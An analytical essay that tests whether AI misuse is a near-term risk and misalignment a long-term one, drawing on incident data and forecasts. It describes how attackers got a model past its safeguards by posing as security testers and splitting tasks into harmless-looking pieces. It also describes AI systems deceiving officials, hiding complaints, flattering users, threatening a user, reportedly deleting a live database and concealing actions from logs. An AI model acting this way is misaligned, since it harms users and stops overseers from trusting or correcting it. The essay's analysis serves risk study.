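# Is the split between AI misuse and AI misalignment a split between near-term and long-term risk?

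## What misuse, misalignment, near-term and long-term mean

Misuse and misalignment are two of the categories into which researchers, AI companies and governments sort AI risks. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster uses software to imitate a grandson's voice on the telephone. Misalignment roughly means that the AI system itself pursues an objective that its builders or users did not intend. Many of the same people also sort AI risks into near-term and long-term, and they tend to treat misuse as the near-term danger and misalignment as the long-term one. Some people openly defend this claim ("the pairing"), and probably more simply assume it.

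Whether misuse is a near-term risk and misalignment a long-term one depends a good deal on what the words mean. "Misalignment" has at least two senses in current use, and "long-term" has more. A writer can win or lose the argument just by switching between senses, so the two distinctions are easier to judge separately.

### Four kinds of risk

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind plans to avoid severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because a hostile person and a hostile machine call for different defences. Their definitions of these risks cover AI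 in general, including the systems people use now.

They define misuse as a user intentionally having the system do harm "against the intent of the developer", such as a hacker getting its help to attack critical infrastructure. When they wrote, most publicly known cases were less ambitious, such as deepfakes that improved a political candidate's image and impersonation in scam calls. They add that one person can use a car as a weapon today, and with enough automation might use a fleet of cars.

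A security ministry that builds its own AI system and uses it against dissidents is both developer and user, so it doesn't act against the developer's intent. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes this case. That limit is sensible for a company worried about strangers abusing its product, but not for anyone asking how long the effects of misuse might last, because governments can do some of the most lasting damage. The plainer definition (harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about) covers the ministry too, and is the better one to keep.

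In Shah and colleagues' scheme, misalignment means that the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They imagine a system that confidently gives answers it "knows" are wrong but that stand up to human checking. A mistake is harm that the system causes without realising it. Their example is an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, using tools such as a computer. The agent runs a power grid and, not knowing that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and burns it out. In a real case, an AI system mistook a sarcastic remark for advice and suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Shah and colleagues expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and they think severe harm is much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. They make a partial exception for military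 uses and for AI research that leads by accident to a dangerous technology.

Structural risks arise where many people, organisations or AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. For example, people might gradually hand over political and economic responsibilities to AI until they have little control left, or a whole society might come to rely on the same assistant for moral decisions, so that the society's values become fixed.

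Two of these four definitions include a condition about time. Shah and colleagues require a mistake to come from a fairly short sequence of outputs, and a structural risk to build up slowly enough that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract it. The definitions of misuse and misalignment include no such condition, so the claim that misuse comes early and misalignment late needs evidence.

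Shah and colleagues say that the four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Other documents divide the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write for governments, uses three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts any failure to operate as the developer or user intended as a malfunction, so that heading covers both mistakes and misalignment.

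### Two senses of misalignment

Distinguishing the senses of "misalignment" requires some background on training. Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning, in which each output gets a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. For chatbots, the score often comes from people's ratings of the answers. Designers can seldom score exactly what they want, so they score a proxy for it, such as clicks in place of satisfaction or a rater's approval in place of correctness.

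Training then pushes the system towards the proxy, even where it differs from the real aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems became better at persuading the people grading them, but their answers were correct no more often than before. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward signal is correct. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because going there had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training.

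Both of these systems are misaligned in the wide sense, which means that an AI system pursues an objective its developers or users did not intend, whether or not it internally represents the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word this way. Its glossary refers to conflict with "human intentions, values, or norms", where the humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. One of its examples is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. This counts as misalignment in the wide sense because nobody intended the chatbot to send such a message.

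Some definitions are wider still. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract, defines an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. No one has written human welfare as a formula, so every reward function differs from it somewhere. This definition therefore covers almost every AI system and is not much use for sorting risks.

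Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to the word "misalignment" for a different reason. They think it can be a euphemism. Someone whose job application or credit score has suffered from a biased automated decision would use a harsher word. The term also leaves open what the system should align with, since a person's goals, interests and expressed preferences can all differ. These are fair complaints, though the wide sense of the term does at least include the harm to the rejected applicant, which some narrower definitions would exclude.

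In the narrow sense, an AI system is misaligned only when it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. People who discuss "loss of control" often have such a system in mind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that the literature often links loss of control closely to misalignment, and argues that people could also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

But Shah and colleagues, who wrote this definition, read "knowingly" very loosely. They ask whether the harmful output comes from intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a small detector, to read it off the model's internal activity, even if the system can't put it into words. Extrinsic reasons lie in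 the outside world. If an AI system makes a decent joke about death to a user who is sitting at a funeral, the joke is a mistake, because the harm depends on a fact that nobody gave the system.

This reading is broad enough to cover everything on Shah and colleagues' list of misaligned systems, which includes software that disproportionately rejects loan applicants from minority groups, chatbots that praise an argument because the user said they liked it, and an imagined stock-trading system that training has led to "honestly believe" its insider dealing is legitimate. These systems do little or no scheming, so the narrow sense has a strict version and a looser one, and the looser one overlaps heavily with the wide sense. It still excludes harm that depends on facts the system never had, harm that arises only between many parties, and anything the developer is content with. Suppose a video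 company wants its recommendation system to maximise viewing time, and the system does so while its users lose sleep they would rather have had. The system has done what its developer wanted, so it is misaligned only in the wide sense, which also covers users' intentions.

A hypothetical case shows why the choice of definition matters. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to manage its waiting list. The maker trained the agent by rewarding it for shortening the list, as a proxy for patients being seen sooner. The agent calls each patient once, at midday, and removes anyone who doesn't answer. The list gets shorter, but several people miss treatment, which neither the hospital nor the maker wanted.

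In the wide sense this is misalignment and there is nothing more to settle. In the narrow sense, with "knowingly" taken as most people would take it, the label depends on what was going on inside the agent. If nothing in it corresponded to the staff's likely objection, the hospital has suffered a mistake. If the agent's working notes observe that the staff would object and that the log should therefore leave out the calls, it has suffered misalignment. On Shah and colleagues' looser reading both versions are misalignment, because the fault sits in the reward that the maker supplied. (Had a manager told the agent to get rid of the expensive patients, it would be misuse.)

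Two careful people can agree on which patients missed appointments and when, but disagree about whether misalignment has hurt anyone at this hospital. Someone using the everyday narrow sense might report that it hasn't yet, while a colleague using the wide sense reports that the harm started last Tuesday. A fair amount of disagreement about whether misalignment is a problem for the future comes from using the word in these different senses.

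### What people have meant by near-term and long-term

"Near-term" and "long-term" are less clear than "misuse" and "misalignment". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers on AI ethics and society mixed together four different dimensions when they used these terms. The dimensions are capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. Capabilities is whether the concern is with current AI systems or much more advanced ones. Impacts is whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future. Certainty is whether the problem is well understood or speculative. Extremity is whether one cares about effects of every size or mainly about very large ones. Each dimension is a spectrum, and a person's view can fall anywhere on each.

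Their table of existing definitions shows that writers use the terms inconsistently, sometimes switching criteria between near-term and long-term. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when their impacts fall, as those society is "grappling with today", but defined long-term issues by capabilities, as those that arise only, or far more, once AI is much more advanced. Seth Baum used capabilities for both, contrasting "existing and near-term AI" with AI that could radically transform the world. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh added certainty, describing immediate challenges as having "fairly clear players and parameters" and longer-term concerns as "less certain". Edward Parson and colleagues added the size of the impact, describing the far end of the field in terms of existential risks from extreme advances.

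Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that "near-term" and "long-term" each name a cluster of features. "Near-term" tends to refer to problems that arise soon, from current systems, with mostly immediate consequences. "Long-term" refers to problems that arise far off, from very advanced systems, with severe and very lasting consequences. These features do go together to some degree. For example, work on the largest possible harms usually involves some speculation. But showing that a risk has one feature of its cluster does not establish that it has the others.

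Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example from 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the idea, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that superhuman AI threatens humanity. He cited a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never relied on superintelligence being imminent. Etzioni had used evidence about timing to dispute a claim about how extreme the risk was. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, the two sides actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem now.

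If "long-term" means both "from advanced AI" and "with lasting effects", the clusters also leave out the lasting effects of present-day AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers may neglect these effects. They ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how data-hungry applications will affect privacy norms in the long run. They say their own work is mostly about the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term capabilities, which they think others have overlooked. They recommend stating whether a claim is about current or advanced capabilities, and whether it is about immediate or distant impacts.

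Few people seem to keep the timing of a risk separate from its severity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasts them all with "immediate" and "tangible" ones. It also finds that writers who worry about existential threats are similarly loose, often failing to separate "catastrophic" from "existential" risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) proposes to organise risks by scope and severity to see which need immediate attention and which need longer-term preparation, which seems to assume that the size of a harm determines how soon it needs attention.

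Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotype in which one camp worries about "near term" social harms that are already happening, and the other about "long term" harms from "misaligned" AI. The stereotype links misalignment to the long term but doesn't link misuse to the near term. The standard near-term issues that Prunkl and Whittlestone listed in 2020 were data privacy, algorithmic bias, accidents with self-driving cars and the ethics of autonomous weapons, and hardly any of that is misuse in the sense of a person setting out to do harm. Shah and colleagues give algorithmic bias as an example of misalignment, so at least one kind of misalignment is a standard near-term issue.

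### Onset, duration and lead time

Onset, duration and lead time are clearer terms for comparing misuse with misalignment than "near-term" and "long-term", and can mostly replace them. Onset is the date a harm begins. Duration is how long it lasts. Lead time is how long before onset preventive work must start to help.

Onset, duration and lead time can differ widely within a single case. Suppose a bank switches on a loan-scoring model in January 2027, and the model turns down sound applicants from one district. Onset is January 2027. The harm lasts far longer than the software is in use, because a family that cannot borrow does not buy a home, and twenty years later it has no home to sell or leave to its children. The lead time is three years, because the bank could have caught the fault only with repayment records from that district, which take that long to collect, so the work had to begin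 by January 2024. Neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes this risk well, and neither label is needed once the three figures are known.

Bristow and colleagues make two compatible objections to the old labels, the first about duration and the second about onset. They call "near term" inaccurate because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. They call "long term" inaccurate because AI that escapes its makers' control may do significant harm within a decade, "if not already".

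People most often forget lead time, which matters at least as much as onset for deciding what to work on today. The latest useful starting date is the onset minus the lead time. If a harm will begin in January 2028 and six months' work can prevent it, the work can wait until July 2027. If another harm will begin only in January 2036 but needs nine years of preparation, that work has to start in January 2027, six months before work on the earlier harm. Shah and colleagues reason this way about severe harms in general. They argue that society cannot wait to see such harms happen before deciding how to mitigate them, so the research has to come before the clear evidence does. Sceptics can dispute the lead time as well as the danger. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and asked how anyone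 could "productively worry about this problem now". That is partly a claim that early work would be wasted, and it could be right even if the danger is real.

The horizon of an AI system's goal is how far ahead the goal reaches, which is separate from how soon the system could cause harm. Shah and colleagues distinguish misaligned systems with short-horizon goals from those with long-horizon goals. A chatbot that flatters a user has a short-horizon goal, because it aims at nothing beyond its current answer. Their long-horizon example is an imagined system that helps to plan a city, settles on one layout for every neighbourhood, and then fabricates polls and hides complaints to get the layout built. They consider long-horizon goals harder to deal with and more likely to lead to severe harm, which may be one reason why misalignment is seen as a long-term problem. But a system with a goal that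 spans decades could start doing damage in its first week, and in 2025 Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that developers would have powerful AI by 2030.

If "near-term" and "long-term" refer only to when a harm begins, we can test the claim that misuse belongs in the early column of the table below and misalignment in the late column. Cases of early misalignment or late misuse would count against it, and neither is hard to find. "Late" here means only that the harm has not happened yet; it might be three years away or thirty.

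| | Early onset: already happening | Late onset: has not happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A fraudster uses AI to imitate a relative's voice in a scam call. | One person uses AI to turn a whole fleet of cars into weapons. |
| **Misalignment** (wide sense) | A loan-scoring system rejects sound applicants from a minority group, though its makers wanted it to judge only creditworthiness. | A city-planning system deceives officials and hides complaints so that they build the layout it favours. |

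## The case that misuse comes first and misalignment later

The head of an AI company and several eminent scientists support the idea that misuse comes first and misalignment later. Two of the idea's supporters think that catastrophe from misaligned AI is the most speculative danger of all. The supporters don't all mean the same thing by the idea, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

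### Who puts misuse first

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article in The Independent prompted by a film about a superhuman machine. They placed autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term, and machines that repeatedly improve their own design further off. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". This nearly matches the pairing of misuse with the near term and misalignment with the long term, although "who controls it" includes careless owners as well as malicious ones.

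In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI risks fall into three groups (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei, 2023). Short-term risks were problems that AI systems already had or were about to have: privacy, copyright, bias, factual errors and the potential to generate propaganda. Medium-term risks were two to three years away, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, particularly with biology. Long-term risks came from increasingly autonomous systems that people might struggle to control and that might, at the extreme, threaten humanity as a whole. Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* that Amodei had used the same three groups two weeks earlier.

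Amodei wanted the senators to focus on the medium-term risks, which he told them presented "an alarming combination of imminence and severity" (quoted in Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He thought the long-term risks might be real but were too abstract for policy to address directly, and suggested dealing with more imminent risks first, partly as practice.

Amodei's testimony only roughly fits the pairing. Bias and factual errors are mostly unintended, and he listed them as already present in 2023, before large-scale misuse. He also said that the highly autonomous systems of the long term could "be misused or simply make catastrophic mistakes". His order was unintended harm and some propaganda, then destructive misuse, then loss of control, with misuse also possible at that last stage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who testified at the same hearing, likewise began with discrimination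 as an immediate risk, moved on to disinformation and ended with loss of control. He divided the severe risks into intentional harm by malicious people and unintentional harm by misaligned systems, but didn't say which would come first.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, draws the contrast more sharply. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes him as saying that the risk of bad actors misusing AI is "already here" (Fortune ran a version of the article in August 2025 and republished it in March 2026). He cited fake videos and cyberattacks, and thought viruses might follow very soon. He called this very different from the risk of AI "itself becoming a bad actor", which he connects with superintelligence. He estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity after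 superintelligence arrives. He is plainly right that misuse has begun. But an AI that seeks to survive and gain control is an extreme form of misalignment, so his contrast leaves open whether milder forms have begun too.

Some people who doubt that superhuman AI is a useful idea also support something like the pairing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they had rearranged their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.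 They expect caution to slow adoption further in high-stakes work. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

They expect people and organisations to stay in control throughout this slow change. They point to audits, live monitoring, limits on what each system can access, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They also predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

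Narayanan and Kapoor use "misalignment" in roughly the wide sense, but they set aside "everyday cases", such as toxic chatbot answers, and consider only catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because measurements can't settle it.

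This claim is about how certain a risk is, which Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguished from how soon it might arrive. A speculative danger, if real, could be close. So Narayanan and Kapoor support the pairing of misuse with the near term and misalignment with the long term less than their prediction of gradual change might suggest, though some of their reasoning supports it considerably.

### Why misuse might come first

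Misuse requires a person willing to do harm and an AI system that can do part of the work. Many such people already exist. Suppose a gang wants to empty pensioners' bank accounts, which takes ten steps, from finding names to laundering the money. An AI system that can do six of them is useful because the gang can do the other four. A misaligned system trying to take the money for itself would have to do all ten without its owner noticing.

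An AI takeover would require far more. The system would need an objective that conflicted with what people wanted and lasted beyond a single task. It would have to work for long stretches without anyone correcting its errors, and plan over months or years while hiding what it was doing. It would also need access to power, such as money, computers, weapons or people willing to act for it. A serious shortfall in any of these would probably prevent the takeover.

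Any skill that an AI system could use to seize control is one that a person could use the system for too. If a system can break into a power grid for its own purposes, it can break into one for a customer. As long as malicious people can get hold of the same systems and make them obey, they should be able to do great damage no later than a system can do it alone, and probably earlier, because people can make up for whatever the system still does badly.

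Slow adoption widens the gap, because a misaligned system can do little until some organisation gives it access to something important. Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations will demand good behaviour in small matters first. They imagine a robot that is sent out to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. In a follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, however, they concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Their relative calm about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and whether society invests in defence.

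Misuse is also hard to prevent by training the model. If someone asks for a persuasive email, the model can't tell whether it is for marketing or phishing, because the request doesn't reveal the harmful part of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers and the screening of orders for biological materials. They call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem". That seems too relaxed, but a developer that finds its own model deceiving people can at least examine and retrain it, whereas it can't retrain the people who misuse the model.

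One weakness of the argument is its assumption that malicious people can use the same systems as everyone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and says that safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos can do for a hacker. Such safeguards delay misuse but do much less to delay misalignment, because the developer's own staff work with the strongest model from the moment it exists and are the first people exposed if it has the wrong objective. A careful enough company could in principle encounter dangerous misalignment before outsiders had the chance to commit comparably dangerous misuse.

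Slow adoption is doubtful too. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project dispute that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can rely on control without alignment, and that calling a risk speculative justifies giving it low priority. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes some of the same points with another year's evidence, and suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Some organisations have deployed AI without waiting for proof that it behaves well. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) lists a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on a task in a test environment.

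The argument's biggest weakness is that it compares the easiest kind of misuse with the hardest kind of misalignment. A fair comparison would match a scam with a small misaligned harm, or an engineered pandemic with a takeover. A small misaligned harm can occur without bad intentions, if a developer rewards the wrong thing and a user relies on the result. The argument doesn't show that such harms come later than scams. At most, it shows that catastrophic misuse comes before catastrophic misalignment.

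### Three versions of the claim

People who say misuse comes first could mean that all the harm AI does today is misuse, or only that most of it is. Or they could mean that a person will have intended the first catastrophe AI contributes to, on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

These claims are largely independent. Someone could believe that biased algorithms do more damage today than fraudsters and still expect a terrorist to cause the first AI catastrophe, while someone else could believe that nearly all present harm is fraud and expect the first catastrophe to come from a misaligned AI. Counts of past incidents can provide good evidence about present harm, but little about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

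Hinton's "already here" is compatible with all three claims but doesn't establish any of them. Amodei's testimony lists bias and inaccuracy as current problems, which contradicts the claim that all present harm is misuse. It supports the claim about catastrophe fairly directly.

### What the incident records show

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI from the public and from experts. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use a large language model to label each incident by cause, type of risk and severity, and publish the results in a tracker. About half of the incidents carry the label "intentional". The largest category is malicious actors, and the vast majority of its cases are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The next largest is failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves.

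In MIT's yearly figures, the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that the tracker attributes to people rather than to AI. The share due to AI systems lacking capability or robustness fell. Much of this shift seems to come from systems that generate video, voices or images. Reports about them have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of the total.

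These figures refute the claim that all present harm is misuse, unless the labels are wrong for nearly half the database. But they don't show that the other half is misalignment. In Washington state, for example, seven people were reportedly injured when a navigation system sent a double-decker bus towards a low bridge. The system most likely didn't have the height of the bus, which Shah and colleagues would call a mistake. A defender of the pairing could instead argue that today's harms are misuse and mistakes, with hardly any misalignment. Whether that argument works depends on individual cases, such as chatbots that flatter their users.

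The claim that most present harm is misuse is harder to judge. If the intentional share averages about half and has been rising, it is probably above half for recent years, so the claim may well be narrowly true of recently reported incidents.

However, reported incidents are a skewed sample, because reporting is voluntary and some harms are much easier to report than others. A fake video of a famous doctor selling face cream leaves behind the video, angry customers and perhaps a fact-checker's article, whereas someone wrongly denied a loan by a scoring model may never learn that a model was involved. A fault that slightly harms a million people may also enter the database once or not at all, while each reported fake video gets its own entry.

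The habits of the people who compile the records also matter. Atherton, who writes the database's roundups, described the 109 records it added between February and April 2026. The table sorts the groups in that roundup by whether the harm was mostly intentional. The sorting is rough because some groups contain both intentional and unintentional cases.

| Kind of incident | New records | Did someone mostly intend the harm? |
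|---|---|---|
| Scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media | 22 | Yes |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 | Yes |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and harassment | 11 | Yes |
| Hacking and other hostile uses | 5 | Yes |
| Privacy, identity and likeness | 12 | Mixed |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 7 | Mixed |
| Gambling and profiling | 3 | Mixed |
| False citations and other errors in formal documents | 10 | Mostly no |
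| Chatbots and companions, including self-harm | 9 | No |
| Vehicles, robots and clinical devices | 7 | No |
| Agents and workflow tools | 7 | No |

The four deliberate groups make up 54 of the 109 records, again about half. But Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking services in south-eastern Europe intensively for cases the database had missed. At least nine of the 22 scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and most of those were from 2023 or 2024. Without these nine, the deliberate groups would make up 45 of 100 records. If Atherton had spent the spring searching court filings about welfare algorithms instead, the deliberate share would probably have been lower. Because the share changes so easily with where someone searches, it can't support a firm claim about what "most" harm is.

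A language model assigns the tracker's labels, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot study of how well such models do this. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents from their reports, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a single answer for each. The researchers compared those answers with the output of eight models, including the one the tracker was using. The models did best on labels for cause, which include whether the harm was intentional. All eight agreed with the experts' final answers more often than the two experts had initially agreed with each other.

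That is somewhat reassuring about the "about half" figure. But ten incidents is a very small sample, and the researchers chose them to cover every category of risk. The mix of cases therefore differs from the database's, so a model's error rate on the sample may not apply to the whole database.

Measuring severity is a bigger difficulty. Finding out whether misuse accounts for most of the harm, and not just most of the incidents, would require weighting each incident by how bad it was. The researchers measured agreement about severity on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and small disagreements lower the score less than large ones. The two experts scored only 0.31. When trained people who have read the same reports agree so little, adding up severity scores across the database won't show whether misuse did most of the harm.

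Misuse, mainly fraud, accounts for a large and growing share of the AI harm that people report, though nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the harm that happens. The reports of fraud support the claim that misuse is a present danger, but they are not evidence that misalignment is only a long-term risk.

### Would the first catastrophe be misuse?

Amodei's forecast offers a partial test of the claim about catastrophe because it gave a time frame of two to three years from July 2023, which is July 2025 to July 2026. He was worried about misuse "on a grand scale" in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and especially biology.

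In cybersecurity, the forecast has held up well. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

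Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The case shows that misuse can succeed with an unreliable tool. At the time, Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Attackers seem to have got past it within about a year. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of generative AI by attackers. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time caught an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Zero-day exploits target flaws that defenders don't yet know about. The attacker had planned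 to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that. In October, Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) reported that hackers were turning into "AI agent babysitters".

In November 2026 the Swiss authorities confirmed the country's first five attacks using AI agents. Four of them succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026). The same month, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported on a system called exploit_agent. Google's analysts say such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, but succeed on their own.

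AI directly executed or coordinated most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had agents monitor whether security software recognised its malware and, when it did, rewrite the malware until the software no longer recognised it. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African authority. In a separate criminal case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

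Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it says they aren't typical. Anthropic and Google also have teams dedicated to looking for misuse, so that is what they find. But the cases are real, and they show that people can now use AI to do serious damage at a speed that used to require a large, skilled staff. They involve stolen data, extortion and espionage, which are familiar crimes on a larger scale, and none is a catastrophe.

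Amodei expected the worst harm in biology, where his forecast is harder to check. In 2023 he reported that AI systems could supply some of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon that isn't in textbooks or on Google, but only incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years they would supply all of it "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Developers did put guardrails in place, so the absence of an attack doesn't show whether he was right. There might have been no attack even without the guardrails.

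Anthropic's own tests are a better check on the timing. According to Anthropic, its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The safeguards on those models were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic considers its 2026 models capable enough to need stricter protection. The danger Amodei described therefore seems to have arrived towards the end of his window, at least for expert users. People are also attempting this kind of misuse. WDBO, reporting on the same findings, notes a request for Claude's help in making a virus more harmful.

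A capable model and a willing person are not enough for a biological attack. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the attacker must also get materials, use specialised equipment and have practical know-how that nobody has written down. They think society should make those steps harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The same limits apply to conventional weapons. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

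The contrast between easy misuse and difficult takeover is exaggerated when both are catastrophic. A scammer needs little more than a laptop, but a person who wants to kill millions needs the model, the materials, a place to work and enough time before someone notices. A misaligned system would face some of those obstacles too. Misuse is still more likely to cause the first catastrophe, because a person has hands and a bank account and can correct the model's errors, but the difference in likelihood is smaller than a comparison with scams would suggest.

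The hacking cases also weaken one premise of the argument that misuse comes first. In 2023 Amodei could describe most AI systems as passive, saying that they "merely converse with users", and he treated growing autonomy as the source of the long-term risks. Two years later, spies used Claude for hours of work with only a few minutes of human approval. People wanted autonomous systems for honest work as well as for crime, and developers built them. A takeover would still require long-range planning towards the system's own ends and lasting access to power, and forecasts differ widely on when AI might have those. But limited autonomy is no longer a reason to expect misalignment to become a risk long after misuse.

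Even if misuse comes first, misalignment could still be a near-term risk. If someone used AI to cause a catastrophe in 2028 and a misaligned system could cause one in 2030, a government that had treated misalignment as a long-term risk would have two years left to prepare for it.

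## Present harm from misaligned objectives: chatbots that flatter their users

Chatbots often agree with people who are wrong and praise bad plans. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It is the best-documented case in consumer products of what looks like misalignment in the wide sense. If it does real harm, misalignment is a present danger as well as a possible future one.

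One objection to this conclusion is that the worst harms attributed to flattering chatbots, including several deaths, are still only alleged. Another is that flattery is a product decision or an ordinary bug, and that neither counts as misalignment.

### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, scores its models' answers with several reward signals at once. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says these cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI trains the models on the weighted total of these signals, so changing the weights can change a model's behaviour even if every signal stays the same.

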